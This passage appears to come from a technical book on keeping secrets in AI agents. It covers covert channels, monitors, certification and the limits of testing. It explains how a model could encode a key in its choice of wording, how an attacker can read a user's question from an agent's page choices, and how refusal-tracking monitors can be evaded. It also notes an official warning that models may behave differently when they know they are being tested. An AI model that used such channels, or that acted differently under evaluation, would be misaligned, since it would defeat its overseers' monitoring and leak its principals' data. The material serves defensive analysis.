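*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that scores each cable from 0 to 1, with higher scores for cables that resemble those reviewers kept secret. The program treats cables below 0.10 as releasable and those above 0.90 as secret, and people decide the rest. In a test on cables from 1997, it was right on 99.29% of its decisions to release a cable and 81.43% of its decisions to keep one secret. Its designers wanted it to err towards secrecy.

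The department then used it on 121,536 cables from 1998. At first it cleared 72,891, marked 1,427 as secret and left 47,218 undecided. Reviewers checked samples, the data team retrained the program on their corrections, and the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%.

| | Reviewers agreed with releases | Reviewers agreed with decisions to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 99.9% of 1,587 | 86.9% of 1,427 |
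| Second check, after retraining | 99.5% of 2,037 | 58.1% of 405 |

Stehle and colleagues attribute the 58.1% to reviewers who had misread the guidance. If they are right, the comparison exposed a human error that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and agreement with people is an uncertain measure of accuracy.

The department ultimately released 98% of the cables, so a program that released every cable would have matched its decisions 98% of the time. This makes the agreement rates less impressive than they look. Government Executive (2023) reported about 96% overall agreement for the 1997 cables, and if that year had a similar mix, releasing everything would have scored higher. The useful measure is how many cables the program releases that reviewers would have kept secret. The department accepted the program's decision to release about 97,000 cables without a full human review. At the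 disagreement rates in the two checks, reviewers would have held back between 100 and 500 of those, compared with the roughly 2,400 cables they did hold back.

The department judged this acceptable, which was reasonable because most secrets lose value in 25 years and nobody wrote cables in 1998 to fool a program in 2023. By mid-2024, the program had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume people had to read by 80%, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still label training data, check samples, decide the unclear cases and look for new topics. The same month, ARLIS (2024), a US university laboratory, presented a defence research project which holds that declassification must remain centred on people, with technology only assisting them.

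An office assistant sends recent secrets to people who may be trying to obtain them, so the firm can't adopt the department's error rate. It can still use a middle band of scores, as the department does, and have a person decide the uncertain cases that fall in it.

Withholding too much also does harm, and a requester who receives a blacked-out page can't easily tell whether the text needed to be secret. In a survey by the US records ombudsman, OGIS (2025), almost a fifth of federal agencies reported using AI or machine learning to process requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warns that wider use could lead agencies to withhold even more.

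### Rare secrets and false alarms

Secrets are rare in most outgoing mail, so a good checker looks worse in use than in tests. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages and 1% of them contain a secret. The checker catches 95% of the secrets and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages. It then flags 293 messages, of which only 95 contain a secret.

Of the 100 messages with secrets, it catches 95 and lets five out. Of the 9,900 harmless messages, it flags 198. A reviewer therefore receives 293 flagged messages, and only 95 of them, about a third, contain a secret. In general, if p is the share of messages with secrets, c the share of secrets caught and f the share of harmless messages flagged, the share of flags that are real is

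cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

The same checker gives very different results as p changes:

| Messages with secrets, of 10,000 | Secrets that leave | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 on average | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 180 | 84% |

A reviewer who finds that two of every three flags are false may start to approve flagged messages by habit. If this reviewer wrongly released one in ten of the real secrets flagged, the number leaked would rise from five to about 15. Without a reviewer, the firm would have to block all 293 flagged messages, including 198 legitimate ones.

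The checker can still make human review practical. With 12,500 messages a year and the same rates, the firm's managers would review one or two flags per working day instead of approving 50 messages a day, a workload few people would tire of. But about six secrets a year would leave unreviewed, and more if an attacker chose the wording.

### Harmless facts that are secret together

Every decider described so far judges one message at a time, and so can miss aggregation, in which items that are harmless separately are secret together. This happened when the contractor combined answers from a payroll agent and a personnel agent. The British review of data breaches found the same problem in databases, where staff exported whole collections of records.

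Labels handle aggregation badly. Two Low items can be High when combined, but the monitor works only from their labels, so it always labels the combination Low. Somebody has to specify in advance which combinations are secret.

In the credit card example, someone who knows nothing about the sixteen-digit number faces 10¹⁶ possibilities. Releasing four digits leaves 10¹², and three more releases, each of four of the remaining digits, leave one. A limit on each release doesn't limit the total disclosed, because an observer can tell two secrets apart if any of the releases differs between them.

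The supplier could do the same with questions. On Monday it asks when the firm needs the parts, a week later how many it expects to order next year, and then whether to reserve capacity for the spring. The assistant might truthfully answer with a date, a low number and "not yet". A careful reviewer could approve each answer, but together the answers suggest that the firm plans to buy elsewhere. Shim and colleagues list a deliberate version of this as a possible attack on FLOWSEAL, with the attacker splitting one secret over several harmless-looking messages. Chinaei describes another, in which an attacker makes many forbidden requests and learns from the pattern of refusals.

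The natural remedy is to record what each recipient has already received and have the decider check that record before the next release. This is straightforward for typed facts, because code can store that the supplier knows one delivery date and refuse to add next year's quantities. Code can also cap the number of records that leave in a day, which would catch a bulk export. But the record can't include what the supplier has learned elsewhere, and two recipients can share what they have each received.

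With free text, the decider would have to read the whole correspondence for each new message. A person won't do that 50 times a day. A model could, but about half of the correspondence would be the supplier's text, and FLOWSEAL's checker resisted manipulation largely because it never read such text.

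## Information that leaves by unintended routes

Whoever approves a release judges the text of a message, but a program can also pass on a secret through things nobody regards as messages, such as how long it takes to answer or which file it opens. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner.

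### The confinement problem

In Lampson's more obvious examples, the program writes the data to a file its owner can read, or sends the owner a message. Others are harder to spot. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could hold a file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, if the operating system prevents the owner's program from writing to an open file. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that the owner's program can detect changes in speed.

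Cutting the program off from all others would prevent this, but Lampson considered that impractical. He proposed instead that the program remember nothing between calls, which rules out an agent with a memory, and that any untrusted program it calls be confined too. The customer must also determine what goes into the channels formed by the bill and the machine's speed, for example by computing the bill from published prices. Controlling the speed can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its amount. A bill with a restricted form can carry only "a few bits or tens of bits".

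The Orange Book later defined a covert channel as any channel a program can exploit to pass information in violation of the security policy. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read directly or indirectly, such as whether a file is open. In a timing channel, one program changes how quickly the system responds to another.

### Measuring the channels

Developers of the more highly rated systems had to search for covert channels and estimate how many bits per second each could carry. Under the Orange Book's guideline, a rate above 100 bits per second is high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, but the guideline recommends that systems be able to audit channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. These are not firm limits, since according to the guideline, removing every channel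 of 1 bit per second or more may be impractical.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected such estimates to information theory. If a channel carries one binary signal per trial, and other users' activity flips it with probability q, its capacity in bits per trial is

C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

With no interference, the capacity is 1 bit per trial. It falls to about 0.19 bits if a quarter of the signals flip, and to zero if half do. Multiplying the capacity by the number of trials per second gives the rate in bits per second.

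The US National Computer Security Center's guide to covert channels, in *The Rainbow Books*, describes two in an operating system called Secure Xenix. In the first, a low program creates a directory with a higher label, and a high program either puts a file in it or leaves it empty. The low program then tries to delete the directory. The system refuses if the directory contains a file, so each attempt reveals one bit. This channel ran at about 0.5 bits per second on a desktop computer. In the second, the high program fills a table that all programs share, so the low program can't open a file. This channel reached about 48 bits per second.

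Developers can close the second channel by giving each level its own table, though this wastes space. They can slow it by delaying the error message, which barely affects ordinary users because they rarely fill the table. Or they can log its use, which may deter people, but someone reading the log can't tell what leaked if the sender encrypted it.

The guide also criticises the thresholds. In a system that processes 10,000 satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. An acceptable rate therefore depends on the secret's size and how long it stays valuable.

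### Rushby's bypass

The designers of Rushby's network encryption device couldn't remove one unintended route, because packet headers have to bypass the encryption. A Trojan horse in the unverified red component could hide user data in those headers. Rushby judged that a fairly simple censor in the bypass could reduce the capacity for such leaks to an acceptable level, but gave no figures.

Suppose each header names one of 16 destinations and one of four packet lengths. There are 64 possible headers, so each carries at most 6 bits, and 100 packets a second could carry 600 bits a second. If the censor requires all packets to have the same length, the limit falls to 400 bits a second. If it also fixes the destination throughout a connection, the headers carry almost nothing after the first packet, although the timing of the packets may still carry a signal.

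The censor only needs a short list of permitted headers, not an analysis of the red software or a way to detect hidden messages. An analyst can therefore verify the censor and leave the red software unverified.

### Fixed formats and free text

An agent's model can take the place of the red component, with a small program checking its outgoing messages. If a message has three fields and each field has eight permitted values, there are 8³ = 512 possible messages, so each message carries at most log₂ 512 = 9 bits, including its intended content. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the model and has agreed on a secret code with the recipient.

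Suppose the model writes a 20-sentence email and could word each sentence in 16 acceptable ways. The email then has 16²⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible versions with the same plain meaning, so the choice of wording can carry 80 bits beyond that meaning. That is enough to encode the 64-bit key in an email that a careful reviewer would find ordinary.

The old thresholds fit this case badly. An assistant that sent 50 such emails in an eight-hour day could leak 4,000 bits, or about 0.14 bits per second. Under the guideline, that rate is acceptable in most settings, and the guideline recommends only that the system be able to audit the channel. Bits per message and the total bits each recipient has received are more useful measures for agents.

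A content filter barely reduces this capacity. If it rejected half of the 2⁸⁰ versions, the rest could still carry 79 bits, and if it rejected 99.9%, the rest could carry about 70. To match the 9-bit limit of the fixed format, it would have to reject all but 512 versions, in effect creating a fixed format. A guard's filter stages can catch a secret that someone recognises, but they can't set a useful limit on what free text carries.

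Rewriting can do more, because it discards the model's choice of words. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that replaces synonyms with a standard word, puts sentences into a standard form and can have a second model rephrase the whole message. The monitor also keeps a budget of suspected hidden bits for each destination. In testing, a code based on synonyms got through in full when only the default stages were active, but none of the tested text codes carried any information when every stage was active.

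Metere wrote both the codes and the defence, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would work against someone else's code. Rewriting also has to preserve meaning, so a model could still signal by choosing which facts to mention. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the design skips that stage and continues. Metere accepts that one bit can always leak through whether a message is sent.

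### Signals in an agent's actions

An agent also reveals information through the tools it calls and the pages it opens. *Silent Egress* (2026) tests agents by recording their network traffic, because data can leave in a tool call while the answer to the user looks harmless.

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, measured what a website can learn from an agent's visits. The attacker places a link to their own site on a page that the agent reads during ordinary work. The site offers a choice of further pages. If a user asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 in children, the site might offer "Clinical Outcomes" and "Biological Mechanisms", and the agent opens the second. The next page offers "Immune Response" and "Pathogenesis". Each choice helps the attacker narrow down the question, although the agent never sends the question to the site.

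One test compared six kinds of signal. The attacker had to work out which of four topics the agent needed, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the site observes | Most bits per signal | Trials that gave a signal | Correct topic, when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent opens a page | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Which of k pages it opens | log₂ k | 98.7% | 93.8% |
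| How many requests it makes, with k possible counts | log₂ k | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order in which it opens m pages | log₂(m!) | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How long it waits, in b ranges | log₂ b | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| How much data it fetches, in b ranges | log₂ b | 41.5% | 62.4% |

The researchers built their attack on the choice of page because it worked best. Six choices among four pages can distinguish 4⁶ = 4,096 possibilities. Across four agents and three models, the attack recovered the concepts in users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89 out of 1. F1 combines the share of recovered concepts that are right with the share of true concepts recovered. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones, the score fell to about 0.1, so the information came from the choices.

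Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered the scores by at most 0.03. This fits the design of FIDES, which controls the values in tool calls but doesn't hide the planner's choice of calls.

Liang and colleagues' defence fetches every page that a site links to, then lets the agent choose among local copies. When the agent needs something else, the defence mixes that request with decoys. The F1 score on questions fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the number of page fetches rose about fourfold. The attacker still recovered 91% of the true concepts, but among many false ones. This protects less than hiding them would, because an attacker who already suspects something could look for confirmation in the list.

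Agents can also leak information through a service they share. *Beyond Data Privacy* describes attacks on prompt caches, which speed up a reply when the service has recently processed the same opening text. By timing replies, one user can learn how another user's prompt begins. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* warns developers of privileged programs about a similar channel, in which clients at different levels share a queue and can get information from whether it is full. If the firm gives its board agent and supplier agent separate contexts but a common cache, information may still pass between them.

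### What a refusal reveals

Monitors create another channel when they refuse a request. In 1987, Millen listed error messages that deny access as a source of information. Likewise, Copilot's refusal to disclose the email about "Project Bunny" confirmed that the email existed.

Chinaei studied how information can leak through what an agent learns from refused tool calls. Ordinary label tracking follows data that a tool returns, and a refused call returns none. The agent still learns something from the refusal, but a later message that depends on the refusal carries no secret label. Chinaei's monitor therefore records each refusal and blocks the next tool call if it finds a link between the two.

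The evaluation used three hand-built scenarios, only one of which involved a refusal. Of the other two, one tested untrusted data that had passed through several tools, and the other tested records that mixed trusted and untrusted fields. A simple tracker that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed all three attacks. The new monitor blocked all three, and its checks took less than a millisecond. The evaluation did not use a live model, and Chinaei did not measure how often the monitor blocks legitimate work.

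That omission matters because the rule assumes that any call straight after a refusal may depend on it. If the office assistant failed to open the board memo and then tried to tell the supplier to expect an answer later, the monitor would block the message. Taken literally, the published algorithm would count that block as a new refusal and stop the next call too. An attacker might also evade the rule by waiting, as Chinaei acknowledges.

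A simpler precaution is to make refusals less informative by having the monitor give the same reply for a forbidden file as for a missing one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly recommends that success and failure return results in the same form and take the same time, because an error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition leaks one bit per run. This hides the difference from an outside observer, but an agent that needs the result will still act on it, and those actions may reveal it.

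### Error, injection and deliberate signals

Arguably, most firms should give covert channels low priority. A classic covert channel needs a sender that encodes the secret and a receiver that knows the code. An assistant that carelessly mentions the new production line does so in plain words, and the EchoLeak attack put data directly into a web address. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks through agents' answers, retrieved documents and tool calls. Leakage fell sharply when the requests were no longer designed to extract private data. A firm whose assistant can email any file to anyone should fix that before worrying about secrets encoded in the assistant's choice of synonyms.

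Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, give some support to both sides. They wanted multilevel systems to have no covert channels, but accepted most such channels where no Trojan horse could run. To establish that, trained people would have to check every program, and the system could have no command interpreter or similar program that creates code without review. An agent that may follow instructions in a stranger's email doesn't meet this condition, because prompt injection can make even an honest agent send information through a covert channel.

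They also rejected the idea that a slow channel is usually safe. In their example, a channel carries one bit every 1,000 seconds, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question can have the answer sent repeatedly and be 99% sure of it after about five hours.

Links and refusals give the most reason for concern. In Liang and colleagues' attack, the attacker builds the code into the choice of pages, and the agent sends the signal just by doing its job. Hidden codes in wording are a less immediate threat, because the attacker has to get the model to use the code reliably. An attacker with that much control will usually find an easier route until the firm has closed the others.

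Even then, limiting a channel's capacity protects only large secrets. One bit is enough to reveal whether the firm plans to replace the supplier. To prevent a deliberate signal, the firm has to keep the supplier's text, which could contain injected instructions, away from any model that reads the memo.

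## What certification tested and what it would require of an agent

Keeping the supplier's text away from the model that reads the memo protects the firm only if the code that separates them works. In the 1980s the US government began evaluating such code before organisations relied on it to protect classified data. Williams distinguishes three decisions. An evaluation compares a product with published criteria, a certification finds that it meets the technical requirements of a particular site or use, and an accreditation authorises its use. People often call all three certification.

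### The Orange Book's classes

The Orange Book sorts systems into four divisions, from D, for systems that meet no higher standard, up to A. Divisions C, B and A contain six classes, each adding to the requirements of the one before.

| Class | Main additions |
|---|---|
| C1 | Users can keep other users out of their files. |
| C2 | The system identifies each user and records what that user does. |
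| B1 | The system labels data and enforces the two Bell-LaPadula rules. |
| B2 | Developers supply a formal model of the security policy, search for covert channels and control every change to the trusted computing base (TCB). |
| B3 | The TCB is a reference monitor small enough to analyse and test, without code that security doesn't need. |
| A1 | Developers supply a formal specification of the TCB and show, with proofs where tools exist, that it agrees with the policy model. |

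An A1 system does nothing that a B3 system can't do. A1 requires stronger evidence that the system works, but even then the developers may argue informally that the code matches the specification.

From B1 upwards, a team that understands the system in detail has to study its design documents, source code and compiled code. The team looks for any way that a program outside the TCB could read or change data in violation of the policy. Developers must remove or neutralise every flaw the team finds, and retesting must show that the flaws are gone and that the repairs introduced no new ones. A system can pass at B3 only if the team finds no design flaws and no more than a few correctable errors in the code.

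### What an exempt program had to show

A program exempt from the star-property belongs to the TCB, so it must meet the same standard as the rest of the TCB. Williams suggests requiring stronger evidence for a program with a broader exemption, because it could do more damage. By that measure, the print spooler needs stronger evidence than a program that can only move data from Secret to Confidential. If a person operates the exempt program, developers can build in checks for some mistakes and write procedures for the operator to prevent the others.

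The office assistant would have trouble at B1, the lowest class that requires labels. If its model holds the exemption, the model is part of the TCB, and a successful prompt injection is a flaw that gives an outsider forbidden data. The developers could train the model to resist the injection the testers found. They would then have to show that it also resists every rewording and that the training created no new weakness, and nobody knows how to show either. At B3 the model would also be far too large to analyse.

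These problems disappear if the model is outside the TCB and some smaller exempt program, such as the date checker, makes the release.

### The risk index

The class a system needs depends on its data and its users. In June 1985 the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) gave a formula for choosing it. The formula rates the most sensitive data on the system and the user with the lowest clearance:

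| Rating | Most sensitive data | Least-cleared user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unclassified | no clearance |
| 1 | sensitive but unclassified | no clearance, but authorised to see such data |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | (see below) | Top Secret, after a background investigation |
| 5 | Top Secret | Top Secret, after a more thorough investigation |

Top Secret data rates two points above Secret data because its loss would cause "exceptionally grave" damage to national security, compared with "serious" damage for Secret data. Categories that some users may not see add one or two points to the data's rating, so Secret data with such a category can reach 4. Users with access to categories can rate 6 or 7.

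If the data's rating R_max is higher than the user's rating R_min, then

risk index = R_max − R_min.

Otherwise the index is 0, or 1 if some users lack access to a category on the system. Each index has a minimum class:

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 for sensitive data | C2 for sensitive data |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
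| 5 to 7 | beyond current technology | beyond current technology |

In a closed environment, unlike an open one, the organisation has good reason to believe that nobody has put malicious code into the applications. *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (Neugent and Olson, 1985) explains these choices. Its table, published the same day, allows an A1 system at index 5 in a closed environment, so the experts had apparently not quite agreed on the limit of the technology.

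Secret data on a system with uncleared users had an index of 3 − 0 = 3, which required B3 in an open environment. For Top Secret data the index was 5 − 0 = 5. No class was sufficient for an index of 5, so the organisation had to add physical security, personnel checks or administrative controls.

### The index of an agent that reads the web

Applying the formula to an agent requires deciding who its users are. Besides the people who log in, the 1985 guidance counts anyone who receives the system's output or supplies its input, unless a responsible person reliably reviews the classification of that material. This definition predates the web, but it fits an agent that browses, because anyone can publish a page and usually nobody reviews it before the agent reads it. Every author of a web page is then a user with a rating of 0.

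| Agent | Data | Least-cleared user | Index | Class in an open environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret files, fully cleared staff, no outside text | 5 | 5 | 0 | C2 |
| The same agent with access to the open web | 5 | 0 | 5 | beyond 1985 technology |
| Secret files and the open web | 3 | 0 | 3 | B3 |
| Office assistant with board papers and suppliers' mail | 1 | 0 | 1 | B1 |
| The same assistant, with board papers in a category of their own | 2 | 0 | 2 | B2 |

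Web access alone raises the first agent's index from 0 to a level that no computer could safely support in 1985, regardless of the clearance of the person instructing the agent.

The office assistant has a much lower index because the guidance rates ordinary financial and proprietary data at 1, though it allows a higher rating when very large sums are at stake. But even B1 requires the system to label its data and enforce the labels, which few offices do.

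Neugent and Olson give an example in which unreviewed output raises the class of system required. A system holds Secret data, and its least-cleared users have Confidential clearances, so the index is 1 and a B1 system is enough. If someone forwards a supposedly unclassified report from the system to an uncleared person without checking it, that person becomes an indirect user. The index rises to 3, and B1 is no longer adequate. Similarly, the supplier becomes a user of the office assistant when the assistant sends it a reply that nobody has checked. A manager can prevent this by reviewing every reply, but the supplier is still a user because it writes input that nobody reviews.

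An agent will usually be in an open environment too. Neugent and Olson warn that an interface can offer so many capabilities that users can enter malicious logic through it. A planner that reads free text has such an interface, because a stranger can put new instructions in an email. Neugent and Olson give guards and message handlers as examples of programs with interfaces narrow enough for a closed environment. A tool that accepts only an order number and a date would probably qualify, which is another reason to prefer narrow tools.

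The index is crude because it gives the same result for an agent on the live web as for one that reads a copy of the web delivered over a one-way link, although the second agent can't send anything back. A Navy report, *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems*, proposes a fuller method that also considers the communication path between the user and the system, the processing power on the user's side and how flexibly the user can direct the system. An agent that takes open-ended instructions would score badly on flexibility, but a one-way link would count in its favor.

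### The Common Criteria

Around 2000, an international standard called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book. Each higher Orange Book rating required both more features and more evidence, so a buyer knew that every B2 system enforced labels. Under the Common Criteria, the developer states what the product does, which threats it resists and which parts the evaluation covers. A laboratory then examines those claims at one of seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

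A high level means there is strong evidence for the claims, however modest they are. An agent's developer could seek a certificate for the login and logging functions and leave prompt injection out of the evaluation. A buyer would have to read the claims to find this out.

### How the US approves guards today

An office of the National Security Agency (NSA) now runs a separate US regime for cross-domain solutions. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it writes the security requirements, oversees the testing programme and studies threats to the products. Its strategy, Raise the Bar, covers every cross-domain solution that protects classified US government information or that a company sells for export. Adam reports that the office updates the requirements every year to address new threats and newly discovered weaknesses.

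The office keeps a baseline list of approved products, and a cross-domain solution has to be on it before anyone can connect it to the Defense Department's classified networks, though some of the most secret networks may use a different process. The route to approval includes several kinds of test:

| Assessment | What the testers examine |
|---|---|
| Full laboratory assessment | every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use |
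| Delta laboratory assessment | every change since the previous test |
| Regression laboratory assessment | repairs to problems that a full or delta assessment found |
| Ruleset testing | the rules that determine what the product lets through |
| Site-based assessment | the product where it will run, or where staff configure it beforehand |

After approval, the operator has to install patches, accept compliance visits and seek accreditation again every year. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* describes a guard that reached the baseline list after "months of rigorous" laboratory assessment. By then, the Air Force laboratory had supported an older guard, ISSE, for more than 25 years. Testing is only part of the two to five years that Adam allows for a new build. Adam also advises buyers to consider whether they could redesign their system to need no guard, which is good advice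 for a firm planning an agent.

The detailed American requirements are on government networks, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are. Britain and Australia publish more. Australia's *Information Security Manual* requires that cross-domain solutions have separate paths for upward and downward traffic, independent security functions for each path and a protocol break at every network layer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that importers of data convert complex files to a simple format, pass them over a one-way link and verify the result in a separate component.

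The British arrangement would suit an agent and resembles the typed answers in FIDES. A model could convert a supplier's rambling email into an order number and a question type, and the verifier would check only those two values.

### Which parts of an agent could pass

The date checker would be the easiest part of the office assistant to certify. An evaluator could read all of its code in an hour and test all 365 permitted dates. The rule that delivery dates may go to suppliers is also short. Testers can confirm that the software applies this rule, but only the firm can decide whether the rule is right.

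The harness, the ordinary program around the model, is much larger than the date checker, but evaluators know how to examine such code. Garby and colleagues built a machine-checked interpreter for LLMbda, which shows that developers can prove strong properties of a harness's core. Popular products fall far short of this. The Orange Book requires even a B1 system to run its TCB where other programs can't interfere with it. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied would fail B1 on this requirement alone, because their permission checks have no such protection.

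The model can't pass a comparable certification, because nobody can read it for flaws or state exactly what it should do. A developer could still get the rest of the agent certified and treat the model as an untrusted user of it. This would certify the easy parts and leave out the hard one, so a certified date checker would still let a wrong date through. Military certification had the same limit. Evaluators tested the guard, while the government investigated the people who prepared and reviewed the messages. Nothing equivalent to a security clearance covers the model, so the certified parts have to leave it as little discretion as possible.

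### How much testing can establish

Developers can at least test a model many times and count its failures. Suppose it leaks a secret with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a leak, the true leak rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent service that makes 100,000 transfers a day would leak about 30 times a day.

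| Trials without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks per day in 100,000 transfers | Leaks per year by the office assistant, in 12,500 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. To bring the limit down to one leak a year, the large service would need about 110 million trials without a failure. The firm would need about 3.7 million such trials to show that its assistant has at most a 1% chance of leaking in a year. Automated tests on that scale are possible, though someone has to write realistic cases and develop a reliable way to detect a leak.

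The calculation also assumes that real messages resemble the test messages, and attackers have a strong reason to make them differ. Suppose one in a million wordings of an attack defeats the model. A test with 10,000 random wordings has a 99% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who tries a million wordings on a private copy of the model has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it every time.

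Ordinary software, like a model, has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, but an analyst who can read the code can group the inputs that the code handles the same way. If a date checker only compares a date with two limits, a few tests near each limit cover every date. No one can group a model's inputs this way, so each test shows only how the model handled that text.

Testers of a model also face a difficulty that evaluators in the 1980s didn't. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be in actual use. More tests of the same kind would then tighten the bound on how often it fails in tests, rather than how often it fails in use.

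### What a model update does to a certificate

A delta assessment saves work because testers can see what changed. If a developer replaces the image filter in a guard, the testers examine the new filter and its connections and rely on earlier results for the rest. Boebert and Kain's pipeline design makes this easier because each filter has few ways to affect the others.

A new version of a model offers no such shortcut, because training can change any of its weights and nobody can work out from the changed weights which answers will differ. A delta assessment of a model would therefore have to be a full one. So would a regression assessment, because training that fixes one injection may alter responses to unrelated messages. Nor would 10,000 clean trials of the old version provide a bound on the new version's failure rate.

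If the full assessment takes months, as it did for X-ARBITOR, and the provider releases a new model every few months, the certificate could be out of date by the time it is issued. The firm could keep using the version that passed, but a hosted model is available only as long as the provider offers it. The firm would also miss improvements in newer models' resistance to injection.

An agent can change even when its model doesn't, because the notes in its memory affect what it does next. After a month of work, it is no longer quite the agent that the laboratory tested. If the exempt part of the agent reads those notes, each new note is in effect an unreviewed change to the TCB. The rules for B2 systems exist to prevent such changes.

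These are reasons to keep both the model and its memory outside the certified part. Replacing the model would then be like putting a new employee at an approved terminal. The firm would still want to test whether the new model picks the right delivery date, but a wrong date in that test would not invalidate the evidence for the harness or the date checker.

### Official guidance on agents

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents, as SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists three aims: American participation in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.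 The programme may produce standards, but its launch set no test for an agent to pass.

The most detailed advice comes from the Australian directorate and its partners, including NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An office assistant that opens board papers is outside those limits. In 2025, NSA and its partners advised classifying an AI system's output like its input, which would also rule out the reply to the supplier unless someone declassified the date.

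One scenario in the guidance resembles the case of the manufacturing firm. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

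Several recommendations restate the old requirements in new words:

| Joint guidance for agents | Older equivalent |
|---|---|
| A central policy service authorises each request as the agent makes it | a reference monitor checks every access |
| Agents may not change their own privileges | a process can't grant itself an exemption |
| Agents have no write access to logs | the TCB protects the audit trail |
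| Separate agents do different jobs, with strict controls where they hand over work | separate domains with a guard between them |
| Designers or operators decide which actions need human approval | the program can't waive its own review |

The guidance also recommends measures that a 1980s evaluator would have given little credit, such as prompt-injection filters and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. It presents them as one part of a layered defense, which is reasonable as long as nobody relies on them alone.

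The guidance sets no pass mark and contains nothing like the risk index, from which the firm could work out how much evidence its assistant needs. The agencies attribute this to the limits of existing evaluations, which can be sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these limits make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and so they advise keeping agents away from sensitive work. In July, a statement by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that assurance mechanisms must evolve alongside agents' abilities.

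The US government also has a voluntary scheme to review the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) criticises the standards for judging those risks as opaque. Reviewing the dangers a model poses to the country does not certify that an agent built on it can keep a firm's secrets.

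### When the attacker is a model

On 11 June 2026 Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of NSA, an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The tool was Anthropic's Mythos model. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a narrower account from an unnamed official. The official said that in a test Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, the model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

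The two accounts differ a lot, because finding a weakness is easier than using it to get in. Neither account specifies which systems the model examined, what approval they had or whether a guard protected them, so the episode is poor evidence about cross-domain solutions in particular. The official's version still shows that systems the government regarded as highly secure had weaknesses that a model could find quickly.

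This affects how much assurance a certificate gives. The Orange Book describes B3 systems as highly resistant to penetration, and part of the evidence is that a skilled human team tried to break in and failed. A team using a model like Mythos may find flaws that the earlier team missed, and so may an attacker. Evaluators can use the same models to make their tests harder, and a small date checker that has been completely analyzed has few flaws left for any model to find. A large harness that passed because its testers ran out of time is more likely to still have some, and an attacker may find them before the next yearly accreditation.

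## Why most users gave up multilevel systems

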